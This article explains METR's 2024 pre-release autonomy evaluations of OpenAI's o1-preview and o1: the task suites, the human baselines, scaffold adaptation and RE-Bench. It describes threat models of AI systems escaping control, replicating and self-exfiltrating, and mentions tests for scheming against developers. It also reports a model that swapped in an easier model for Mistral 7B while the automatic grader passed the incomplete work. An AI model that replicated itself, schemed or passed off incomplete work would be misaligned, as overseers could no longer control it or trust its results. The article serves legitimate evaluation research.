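# METR's pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1

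## METR, the o1 models and testing before release

In August and September 2024, METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's language models o1-preview and o1-mini shortly before their release. Late in 2024, it tested an early version of their successor, o1. In each test, the model had to complete a multi-step task on a virtual computer without human help.

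Scores rose substantially once METR adapted the prompts and control code through which the models run commands. o1 had apparently trailed a public model, but after the changes it matched people who had two hours per task. METR warned that even the higher scores probably understated what the models could do.

The account of the o1-preview evaluation is based on the METR section of OpenAI's September 2024 system card, not on METR's own longer report. A system card is the safety report a company publishes alongside a model. These evaluations are now dated. The task suite behind METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, to keep pace with newer models. By late 2026, AI systems could find new software exploits, which METR had earlier listed as a future ability.

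### METR and the question of autonomy

METR (pronounced "meter", for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center. It became a standalone nonprofit in December 2023, according to its own list of updates. Its central worry is that humanity might lose control of AI systems that are broadly more capable than people and pursue goals in conflict with human interests. METR argues that decision-makers may not anticipate this danger, and that once it is obvious there may be too little time to respond. It is therefore interested in early warnings based on measurement.

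Autonomy is worth measuring because a model that can chain steps together itself removes a human check. When a model only answers questions, a person has to carry out each step and can stop. An autonomous model could also let a malicious user run an operation too large for any team of people to staff. In the extreme case, called autonomous replication, a system acquires resources such as money and computing power and uses them to keep itself running, perhaps in many copies.

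The extreme case can be tested for before it happens because it breaks down into ordinary computer tasks. OpenAI ran tests of this kind separately from METR. One task was to open an account with a cloud provider and start a machine with a powerful graphics chip. Another was to set up a server running Mistral 7B, a small language model that anyone can download. The hardest was to write a web server that gives access to a language model and uses the Bitcoin network to authenticate requests. The models completed many of the smaller steps but none of the main tasks. The automatic grader occasionally passed an attempt at a main task, but when staff read those attempts, they found major parts missing. In several, the model had used an easier model in place of Mistral 7B.

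On its *Evaluation reports* page, METR lists the o1-preview and o1 evaluations as partnerships with developers, and describes such work as a way both to understand the models and to pilot arrangements for third-party evaluators. METR takes no payment for these evaluations. Donations fund most of its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. So METR was financially independent of OpenAI but depended on it for access, which lasted only days for the near-final o1-preview.

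Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, also tested the models to see whether they would scheme against their developers. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested a pre-release version of o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave three cautions that apply equally to METR's evaluations: the findings were partial and preliminary, an updated version of the model might give different results, and readers should not take the results as a sign that any system was safe to release.

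### The o1 models

Earlier chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o generally begin their answer straight away, but OpenAI trained the o1 family to write out a long chain of thought first. It used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to OpenAI, the models learned through this training to refine their reasoning, try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

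Of the three o1 models, OpenAI described o1-preview as the early version and o1-mini as a faster one that was particularly good at coding. In December, OpenAI (2024) presented o1 as the next model in the series after o1-preview.

The extra reasoning helped on short technical problems. On questions drawn from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers, a version of o1-preview without the final safety training scored 21 percentage points above GPT-4o in the multiple-choice section and 15 points above it in coding. OpenAI cautioned that success on these questions may not carry over to real machine learning research, because an interview question measures about an hour's work, while real research takes from a month to more than a year.

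Another gap, which matters more for METR's tests, is that OpenAI had not trained o1-preview or o1-mini to use tools for running code or editing files. Their training included plenty of reasoning through problems but much less of trying something on a computer, reading the error message and trying again. A test of autonomy consists largely of that process, so a poor score could come from weak reasoning or from unfamiliar tools.

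### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to act on a computer. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, issuing commands and seeing the results until the task ends. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code that turn the model into an agent.

OpenAI used a very simple scaffold for its own replication tests, one that picks the commands out of the model's answer and executes them. With the Mistral 7B task, a run might go like this:

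1. The scaffold sends the model the task, along with instructions on how to write a command.
2. The model reasons about the task and replies with some text that includes a command, say one to list the programs already running on the machine.
3. The scaffold finds the command in the reply, runs it and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The model reads the output and writes its next command, perhaps to download the files for Mistral 7B. The loop then repeats until the model declares the task finished or hits a limit. (OpenAI's hacking tests allowed up to 60 rounds.)

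If the model writes a correct command in a format that the scaffold does not recognise, the scaffold finds nothing to run in step 3, and the attempt may fail. Any score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, and a different scaffold can change it.

METR used a simple, general-purpose baseline scaffold, which was not tailored to any one model, and scaffolds it had adapted to suit o1-preview or o1. Adapting a scaffold is one form of elicitation, which means work done to bring out a model's best performance. Other forms include better prompts and further training. Evaluators differ a lot in how much elicitation they do, and this alone makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI used custom training, scaffolds and prompts in its risk evaluations, while Apollo used basic agents and, in the September card's words, "modest capability elicitation effort".

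A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training, and it may differ from the released version, sometimes by a lot. OpenAI gave a near-final o1-preview twelve attempts at each of a set of high-school-level hacking challenges, and it solved 26.7% of them. The final version solved 43.0%. METR's results for o1 come from an earlier checkpoint, so they don't directly measure the released model.

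### The Preparedness Framework as it stood in 2024

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. It dealt with catastrophic risks, which it defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. It tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A model received one of four ratings in each category. The ratings for autonomy were as follows.

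| Risk level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly instructs it to |
| Medium | Robustly chain together varied actions and acquire resources, such as a rented cloud server; or, with basic scaffolding, complete well-specified coding tasks on a standalone or toy codebase |
| High | Complete open-ended, novel machine learning tasks on a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |
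| Critical | Survive and replicate in the wild at a profit with minimal human instruction; or copy itself out past current security; or conduct AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI rated each model twice, before and after safety measures ("pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation"). It could deploy a model only if the post-mitigation rating was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or below. Exceeding the limit in a single category was enough to trigger the restriction. An internal Safety Advisory Group assessed the evidence, the company's leadership made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

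A rule of this kind depends on accurate measurements. If a tester fails to draw out an ability the model has, the model gets too low a rating and may pass when it should not. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and committed to testing for the "worst known case", including with versions of the model trained for the misuse in question. It still wrote in December 2024 that its evaluations were a lower bound on potential risks, since other prompts, scaffolds or training might reveal more.

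OpenAI rated all three o1 models Low for autonomy and cybersecurity, Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Medium overall. These ratings allowed it to release them. METR's tests complemented OpenAI's own evaluations but gave METR no veto, and OpenAI listed only its own tests as indicators for the autonomy rating.

OpenAI said it rated the models Low for autonomy because they did not advance self-exfiltration (copying themselves out of the company's control), self-improvement or resource acquisition enough to indicate medium risk. The failures on the replication tasks support this. But the second half of the definition of Medium requires only the ability to complete well-specified coding tasks on a simple codebase. OpenAI reported that the final o1-preview, using an off-the-shelf scaffold, solved 41.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500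 real software issues. One could reasonably have rated the models Medium on that basis.

A Medium rating for autonomy would not have changed the release, because OpenAI could still deploy models rated Medium. A corrected autonomy rating would have blocked one of these models only if the original was two levels too low. That is some reassurance about the 2024 decision, even if METR's scores were well below the models' real abilities. It would have been much less reassuring for a model just under the High threshold.

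OpenAI has since replaced this scheme. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and requires safeguards once a model reaches them.

### When the results came out

The results reached the public in stages over about four and a half months:

- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI published the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, with a section on METR's findings. METR dates its own o1-preview report to the same day.
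- **5 December 2024.** OpenAI published the system card for o1. It included a short account of METR's tests on the earlier checkpoint.
- **31 January 2025.** METR published its own update on o1, together with results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

On 17 January, two weeks before that update, METR had published an essay titled "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment". It argues that testing before deployment is therefore not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

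## The task suite and the comparison with people

METR gave the same set of computer tasks to agents and to skilled people, then compared their average scores. This comparison led to the finding that o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task, so the meaning of that finding depends on the tasks METR chose and the people it hired.

### From instructions to a score

A METR task consists of instructions, some starting files and a piece of code that scores the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of munge_data, a task from METR's later HCAST collection that takes people about 56 minutes. The agent must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, so the agent has to infer them from example files.

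The agent works in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. For munge_data, it might open the example files, guess that the new format merges two fields into one, write a script and run it. If the output doesn't match the examples, it can revise the script and try again. Once the agent submits its work, the scoring code returns a number between 0 and 1. Many tasks allow only 0 or 1, while others give partial credit. For munge_data, the scoring code could run the script on files the agent hasn't seen and check the output.

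No person judges the attempt, so competent work on the wrong question can score zero. One task is to find the tallest building in the world in 1972. GPT-4o failed it in one run because it considered only buildings completed that year. o1-preview correctly included older buildings.

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so METR repeats each task and averages the results. In its early 2025 evaluations, it ran almost every model at least five times per task.

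### What the tasks covered

METR described a suite of about 50 tasks in its August 2024 research update, whose method it followed for o1-preview and o1. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), from the same month, gave the number as 77, in 30 "families" of similar tasks. METR also gave 77 in its January 2025 update on o1. It then reused 76 tasks from the o1-preview evaluation to test DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes those tasks in some detail.

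The tasks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, machine learning, and general research and computer use. One task family, web_hacking, might include one task on tricking a website's database into running the attacker's commands and another on planting malicious code in a web page. In the env_scientist family, the agent must work out the hidden rules of a complex environment by observing it and running experiments.

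METR mainly wanted to know whether a model could automate cyberattacks or AI research, or replicate itself and adapt to new conditions. It also included more ordinary tasks because it expected weak general autonomy to limit models in all of these areas. For example, a model that cannot fix its own broken script is unlikely to keep a copy of itself running on a rented server.

The tasks took people between five minutes and eight hours, and few took more than four. METR deliberately made all of them easier than real autonomous cybercrime, replication or AI research. For comparison, an example protocol that METR published in March 2024 includes a 64-to-256-hour task of finding a weakness in a network, writing a worm that exploits it and turning the network into a botnet (a group of hijacked computers).

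Because the tasks were easier than their real-world equivalents, METR argued that a model that matched people on the suite would not necessarily be dangerous, but that falling short would be a good sign that it lacked dangerous autonomous abilities. That second conclusion holds only if the agent had a suitable scaffold and performed as well as it could.

METR kept most of the task families private so that they would not end up in models' training data. It also developed its scaffolds on a separate set of tasks. Otherwise, it could have tuned an agent to the quirks of the test and mistaken that for general ability.

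### How METR measured people

A human baseline is the measured performance of skilled people on the tasks given to a model. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's founder Beth Barnes said that other evaluations often lack such baselines. She argued that evaluators cannot calibrate a model's score unless people do the tasks "in a directly comparable way".

METR hired experts, who connected remotely to the same kind of virtual machine that the agents used. The experts had the same resources as the agents, plus a web browser to fill gaps in their knowledge, but could not use AI tools or download files into the machine. Most had to pass a moderately difficult test in software engineering, AI research or cybersecurity, and could then attempt only tasks in that field or tasks that needed no special expertise.

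Kwa and colleagues report that the people who attempted the later HCAST tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

These professionals were capable but new to each task, and there were few of them. METR acknowledged that it had only a few attempts per task and that completion times varied substantially from person to person.

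### What the two-hour comparison means

According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), o1 with an adapted scaffold performed at a level "similar to that of humans given a 2-hour time limit per task attempt". This limit applied only to the people, and agents had their own limits. In the DeepSeek-V3 evaluation, for example, an agent's run could last up to ten hours.

The comparison is between averages over the whole suite. Suppose the suite had just five tasks, with these invented success rates:

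| Task | Typical time for a person | People with two hours | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a bug in a short program | 10 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| Repair a misconfigured server | 30 minutes | 90% | 40% |
| Convert data to a new format | 1 hour | 80% | 100% |
| Work out a hidden formula | 3 hours | 30% | 0% |
| Speed up a slow program | 6 hours | 0% | 60% |
| **Average** | | **60%** | **60%** |

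The agent averages 60%, the same as people given two hours per task. But it fails most of its attempts at a half-hour repair, and it often completes a six-hour job that nobody finishes within the limit. Perhaps it can already apply the right technique for speeding up the program in the longer task but keeps misreading the server's error messages in the shorter one. The matching averages don't mean that the agent can do every task a person can do in two hours, or that it can't do longer ones.

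The two-hour figure comes from comparing the agent with people at several time limits, as METR did. In this example, people might average 30% with half an hour per task, 60% with two hours, and 85% with eight hours. The agent's average is also 60%, so it matches people given two hours.

Changing the mix of tasks can change the result of this comparison. If METR removed the six-hour task from this imaginary suite, the people's average would rise to 75% while the agent's stayed at 60%, so the agent would no longer match people given two hours.

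METR said it asked the people in its baselines to complete the task and timed them, without telling them how to balance speed against accuracy. It therefore probably worked out the two-hour scores from the recorded times, counting anyone who took longer as not yet finished. People who knew they had exactly two hours might have worked differently, for example by skipping checks or settling for partial credit.

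### Weighting the tasks

The simple average above gives every task equal weight. If a suite contains many near-copies of one task, the average overcounts an agent's skill at that task. In its DeepSeek evaluations, METR reduced the weight of large families of similar tasks by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. Each task in a family of four then counts half as much as a task in a family of its own, so the family of four counts twice as much as that single task instead of four times as much.

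Another solution, from METR's March 2024 protocol, is to sort tasks into levels by how long they take people, average the success rates within each level, and add up the averages. The first level covers tasks that take one to four minutes, the second four to 16, the third 16 to 64, and so on. An agent that scores 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels gets a total of 3.34. Raising 4 to that power gives a time in minutes, here about 1.7 hours. Under this method, adding a dozen short tasks to the suite should not change the expected score, whereas in a simple average it would pull the result towards performance on short tasks.

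OpenAI's account of the o1 result does not include a weighting formula, so the two-hour figure is best read as approximate. The figure is also not equivalent to the time horizon METR adopted later, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

### Weak points in the human data

Some tasks had no proper human baseline. The DeepSeek-V3 evaluation used 83 tasks, made up of 76 older ones and the seven AI research tasks of RE-Bench. Nobody with the right expertise had completed 12 of the 83. METR took the times for three of these from less rigorous trial runs and estimated the other nine by examining the tasks. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), published a month later, reports 18 tasks without a successful expert baseline, even though the suite was smaller.

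Errors in METR's time estimates matter most when the estimate is near the time limit. If METR estimated 90 minutes for a task that takes three hours, people would get credit for work they could not have finished within the two-hour limit. In a simple average of 77 tasks, one such mistake would move the human score by just over one percentage point, and a dozen in the same direction would move it by about 16.

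Failed attempts are a bigger problem, because METR ignored them when it calculated human times for the DeepSeek evaluations. If only one person in three can do a task, and that person takes an hour, the task counts as an hour's work. This makes people look faster than they are and the models look worse by comparison. Kwa and colleagues considered the bias greatest on longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

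Some failures had little to do with ability, so counting every failure would not solve the problem. Under METR's payment scheme, people could earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving on to an easier task. Kwa and colleagues found that people paid for up to eight hours succeeded only about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half, a rate they considered artificially low. The same agent could therefore look better or worse than "people with two hours" depending on how METR treated people who quit.

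Short tasks have a different weakness, which is that a ten-minute task might involve only a few minutes of problem-solving. METR staff watched 50 recordings of people at work and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

The people's unfamiliarity with the work also affects the comparison. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories to both outside contractors and the code's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In one case, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At those ratios, two hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The gap on METR's suite was probably smaller, because METR designed those tasks to need little background knowledge. Still, the two-hour comparison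 is with skilled newcomers, a lower standard than employees who know the project.

### Clean tasks and real work

Automatic scoring limits the kinds of work a task can include. Code can check whether a web server responds correctly, but it is hard to write code that judges whether a research idea was worth pursuing. METR said that it had made some tasks, including one on building a web server, much cleaner and more self-contained than their real equivalents. The later tasks that Kwa and colleagues studied had similar limits. Their environments mostly did not change unless the agent changed something, no other agents competed or cooperated with it, and a single mistake rarely ruined an attempt.

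To measure the effect of "messiness" on success, Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 messy features, such as unclear feedback or a limited resource that the agent could not replace. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. On the HCAST tasks, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length.

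This suggests that o1 would have compared less well with people on messier work. But the estimate comes from tasks with at most 8 features, so extending it to something like a research paper is speculative. The features were also ones the researchers expected to cause trouble for AI models, which may exaggerate the effect. Although models scored lower on messier tasks, they improved on them at about the same rate as on cleaner ones between 2023 and 2025.

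## Adapting the agent to o1-preview and o1, and how the scores changed

o1's rise to the level of people given two hours almost certainly came from the code around the model, since the tasks and the human data were the same with the baseline scaffold as with the adapted one.

### The baseline scaffold and how the o1 models failed in it

METR ran most models on a scaffold called Modular, which was very probably the baseline in the 2024 evaluations. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the original version of METR's time-horizon paper, describes Modular as a basic agent loop in which the model writes one command at a time in Python or Bash (the language of the Linux command line).

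The model can reason before each command, but the loop runs the first command the model chooses, with no separate step for planning, comparing alternatives or checking the command.

OpenAI reported in September that o1-preview and o1-mini seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to feedback in basic scaffolds. Transcripts of older models illustrate such failures. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-3 was reminded of the correct command format and replied with five lines in a different format. In another run, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a misplaced backslash into a Python file, tried many times to fix it, and gave up.

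Yet o1-preview and o1-mini seemed better than public models at writing code in a single step, making sensible plans, and giving advice or suggesting corrections. This combination is odd because a person who can plan a repair, write the code and spot a colleague's mistakes can usually do the repair too. The likely explanation is that the o1 models lacked training with tools.

Six months earlier, METR (2024) had written in its guidelines on elicitation that a model should not be noticeably worse than the previous generation at basics such as following instructions and keeping to the format of its tools. If a new model reasons better than its predecessors but handles tools worse, the scaffold is a likely cause. METR also expected AI companies to build much better agents than its own baseline ones, for example by using more computation to generate better actions, as METR itself later did for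 o1-preview and o1.

In its own tests on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI compensated for the same weakness by using an open-source scaffold called Agentless. It gave each model five tries at producing a candidate patch (a proposed change to the code).

### Advice from o1-preview, actions from another model

In September, METR changed the scaffold so that o1-preview and o1-mini gave advice to other models and the agent chose from several options at each step. OpenAI did not specify in its text which models received the advice, and it gave the number of options only as "n".

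On a task to repair a misconfigured server, a step might have gone like this. o1-preview reads the record of the run and points out that the last change had no effect because the server is still loading an old settings file. Another model, more practised with tools, uses this advice to propose several commands, including one that restarts the server and one that checks which settings file it loads. The agent selects one command, runs it, and adds the output to the record for the next round.

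With this division of labour, o1-preview could contribute its planning and its eye for mistakes without having to operate the tools itself.

### The advisor-actor-rater loop

OpenAI reported in December that the o1 agent chose among six options at each step. METR called the design an advisor-actor-rater loop in its January 2025 update. A scaffold named Triframe has the same three roles. METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, according to its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Kwa and colleagues list Triframe as the scaffold for o1 and also report six options per step. So the two-hour result very likely came from Triframe or a closely related scaffold.

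Each step in Triframe works as follows:

1. As the advisor, the model writes a plan.
2. As the actor, it proposes three commands based on the plan and three that ignore the plan. Ignoring the plan adds variety, which is useful if the plan is bad.
3. As the rater, it gives each of the six commands two scores between −2 and 2.
4. The scaffold averages the two scores for each command and runs the command with the highest average. The other five never run.

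Kwa and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must use an unfamiliar API (an interface through which programs exchange requests). The agent knows that a file on its machine documents the API, but agents typically start by guessing request addresses and read the file only after an error.

Suppose four of the six proposed commands guess an address and two open the file. If the highest-scoring guess gets scores of 1 and 0, and one command to open the file gets 2 and 1, their averages are 0.5 and 1.5. The agent therefore reads the documentation first, although most of its proposals were guesses. With the baseline scaffold, it would have had only one proposal, probably a guess.

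The loop also seems well suited to the strengths METR had noticed in o1-preview. It breaks a long interactive job into small steps, each of which requires a plan, a short piece of code or a judgement about a proposal.

Kwa and colleagues list o1-preview under a related scaffold called Duet, a name that would suit a pairing of two models like the one in September.

### Why choosing among options can help so much

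A small improvement at each step can make a big difference over a whole task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step, it completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Halving the error rate at each step more than triples the success rate. Over thirty steps, the success rate would rise from about 0.1% to 4%.

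This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but in real tasks an agent that has trouble at one step is more likely to fail at the next. An agent that does every step correctly on 80% of tasks and every step wrongly on the rest also gets 80% of its steps right, but it completes 80% of its tasks, and small improvements at each step would raise that figure much less. The calculation also leaves out recovery. An agent can recover from a bad step by reading the error message and trying again, so a real agent with 80% reliable steps might do much better than 11%.

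Having six options to choose from could raise the reliability of a step from 80% to 90%. Suppose the model misunderstands the situation on 10% of steps, and all six of its proposals are then wrong. On the other 90% of steps, each proposal has an eight in nine chance of being right, so a single proposal is right 0.9 × 8/9 = 80% of the time overall. With six proposals, at least one is almost always right when the model understands the situation, because the chance of six independent mistakes is about one in 530,000. A rater that always recognises a good command would therefore bring the reliability of the step to almost exactly 90%, while one that picks at random would leave it at 80%.

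So selection works only if the model can recognise a good command and at least one of the options is good. METR's impression that o1-preview was good at suggesting corrections is encouraging on the first point. On the second, Kwa and colleagues give an example of a failure that selection can't fix, because a rater can only choose among the commands that actors propose. In one hacking task, agents had to open a file whose text encoding they did not know. Even the best models tried one encoding after another. The standard command "file" would have identified the encoding, but the researchers never saw an agent run it.

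### The scores before and after

Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and a stronger one in October. The comparison in METR's September results must be with the June model, since the other had not been released yet. For o1, the comparison is with the October model. OpenAI presented both sets of results in charts without printed values, so the table gives only the order.

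| Model tested | With the baseline scaffold | With an adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Below public models | About level with the June Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| o1-mini | Struggled with tools and feedback | About level with the June Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| o1 (earlier checkpoint) | Slightly below the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and level with people given two hours per task |

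In each case, the Claude model ran on the baseline scaffold.

In METR's January 2025 update, the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed as well as people given about one hour per task. Baseline o1 did slightly worse, and adapting the scaffold raised it to the level of people given two hours. This doesn't mean its success rate doubled, because people's average score need not double when they get a second hour.

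The two evaluations also used different Claude models for comparison, which makes the progress from o1-preview to o1 look smaller than it was. With an adapted agent, o1-preview only matched the older Claude model, while o1 outscored that model's stronger successor.

Kwa and colleagues later reported success rates for the same models on HCAST, METR's newer task collection. o1 averaged 54% and o1-preview 44%, both on scaffolds METR had adapted for them. On the Modular scaffold, the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 46%, the June version 38% and GPT-4o 30%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 charts because the tasks are different, but they give some idea of scale. o1 is again ahead of the October Claude model, and o1-preview is somewhat ahead of the June version, which it had only matched in September 2024.

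### Was the comparison fair?

The adapted agent, Triframe, used more computation than Modular. Modular needs one model response at each step. Triframe needs a plan, six proposals and two rounds of scoring, which makes nine responses if each round covers all six commands. Arguably, o1 should be compared with a model that also gets nine responses per step.

On the baseline scaffold, giving the competing models more tokens (the small chunks of text in which computing use is counted) probably wouldn't have changed their scores much. Kwa and colleagues found that all the models they studied did better with more tokens, but most levelled off far below the maximum they were allowed. Extra computation helps an agent only if the scaffold uses it well, and Modular has no way to use it to compare options.

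The extra computation is a weaker objection to the comparison with people, because a person at a keyboard also thinks of several commands and rejects most of them before typing one. Cost doesn't support the objection either, since Kwa and colleagues calculated that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would cost for the same task.

The choice of scaffold for the rivals is more of a problem. Take two imaginary models:

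| | Baseline scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 55% |
| Model B | 50% | 52% |

If an evaluator compares A on the adapted scaffold with B on the baseline scaffold, A leads by five points. A still leads by three when both use the adapted scaffold, so the unequal comparison overstates its lead by two points. If B had instead risen to 60% on the adapted scaffold, A's lead would have come entirely from the difference in scaffolds.

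METR checked this for o1-preview, and OpenAI reported that the adaptations had "smaller, mixed effects on performance for other models", so the rivals look more like the B in the table than the B that rises to 60%. This is the best evidence that the baseline scaffold had limited o1-preview in particular, and that METR had not just found a better scaffold for every model. OpenAI's December account of o1 does not report the same check. o1's lead over the October Claude model is therefore less certain than its match with people, which doesn't depend on how METR treated the rivals.

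Even the September check has a gap, because METR tried o1-preview's scaffold on other models but didn't design one for each of them. Those models might have gained much more from changes tailored to them. On at least one benchmark, better elicitation greatly raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model METR used as its yardstick. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

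However, Kwa and colleagues report that the original June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each received about two to three engineer-weeks of elicitation work, more than any other model in their study. The October version received at most minor changes, which is another reason to put more weight on o1's match with human performance than on its lead over the October version.

### Whose ability did the September agent measure?

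When o1-preview advises and another model acts, the score reflects both models, so we can't tell how much o1-preview contributed without knowing which model it advised. A score matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would mean the advice helped a lot if METR paired o1-preview with GPT-4o, but the advice may have added nothing if the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself.

This also makes it harder to interpret the finding that the adapted scaffold had smaller effects on other models. The scaffold may have brought out abilities that o1-preview already had, or it may have given the part of the job o1-preview did badly to a model that did it well. Both explanations predict smaller effects on other models, the second because models that could already operate the tools would gain less from the handover.

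The ambiguity matters less for judging the risk of a release, because anyone with access to o1-preview could combine it with another model in the same way. The risk then depends on how much o1-preview's release improves the best available agent. On METR's suite in September, the adapted agents only matched what people could already get from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold.

The o1 result is easier to interpret. Kwa and colleagues describe Triframe as using the same model to write the plan, propose the commands and score them. Starace likewise describes it as a single-model loop of planning and voting. If METR's late-2024 scaffold worked this way, o1 did all of the reasoning behind the two-hour result, and the scaffold only organised it.

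Differences in scaffolds affect claims about the models' behaviour as well as their scores. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause and found that o1 got stuck repeating a failed action in only 2 of 32 failures, compared with more than a third of 31 failures for a GPT-4 model from November 2023. They treat this as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes, which may well be right, though some of the improvement could come from the change of scaffold. GPT-4 ran on Modular, while o1 ran on Triframe, where the rater can reject a command that has just failed. Half of o1's failures still came from abandoning the task too early, for example by submitting an answer without verifying it, despite Triframe's six options and two scores.

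### Do different models need different scaffolds?

The mixed effects METR saw in 2024 also appear in later models. In its 2026 note, METR reports preliminary signs that OpenAI's GPT-5 does better with Triframe, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct, a simple loop very similar to Modular. The note describes Triframe as suited to reasoning models in general, not only OpenAI's.

Starace tested scaffolds more systematically, using three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. One scaffold was ReAct. Another, based on Triframe's idea but implemented differently, divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a full plan before it used any tools. On the harder questions, changing the scaffold moved accuracy by 28 percentage points for Claude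 Opus 4.7 but only 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so some of the difference may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organise the work. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, the feature that set o1 apart.

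In Starace's results, the Claude models did better on the harder questions with the planner, actor and rater than with ReAct, while GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did not. This doesn't fit a simple rule that OpenAI's models need a more elaborate scaffold and Anthropic's don't. Starace had also predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data did not support this.

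Tailoring a scaffold to a model does not guarantee a higher score either. In a 2026 note, METR compared its general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of the resampled datasets METR used to estimate its uncertainty. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR suggests the products did not score higher partly because people mostly use them interactively. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work, although there was no user.

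## Results on AI research tasks

In September 2024, o1-preview made little progress on most of METR's seven AI research tasks. By November, on what were almost certainly the same tasks, it outscored human experts in the first few hours of work. By then, METR was running it in a different scaffold and counting the best of several attempts, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Why METR tested AI research separately

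A model that can do AI research might help build a better model, which could then do more research. As a result, models' abilities in areas other than research, such as hacking, could grow quickly. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview recorded in December 2024, Neev Parikh, one of the METR researchers who worked on the tasks, therefore described AI research ability as an early warning of other dangers. Parikh added that a model could be very good at speeding up research without being able to replicate itself.

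The two abilities also require different levels of reliability. Barnes argued in *METR Updates & Research Directions* that an agent gathering resources on its own while people try to stop it must make few mistakes. A company automating its research can tolerate an agent that often wrecks its own work, because staff can build safeguards around it and keep whatever succeeds.

Later results suggest that a model's performance on general autonomy tasks is a poor guide to its performance on AI research tasks. In March 2025, METR found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than o1-preview on the general autonomy tasks, but on the research tasks it did only about as well as GPT-4o and worse than every other leading model in the comparison.

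### The seven tasks

METR published the tasks in November 2024 under the name RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Benchmark. In each task, a person or an agent tries to improve a number, such as a program's running time or a model's prediction error.

| Task | Goal |
|---|---|
| Optimise a kernel | Speed up a small, low-level program that runs on a graphics chip |
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what it does |
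| Scaling law experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger model |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without common operations such as division |
| Fix an embedding | Repair a language model that has a scrambled table of word representations |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Use reinforcement learning to make a small, old model better at answering questions |
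| Rust CodeContests | Write a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in the language Rust |

METR wanted some progress to be easy and a perfect score to be nearly impossible, so that the tasks would distinguish among weak models as well as among strong ones. It also gave some tasks an unusual feature so that a model could not simply reproduce a tutorial from its training data.

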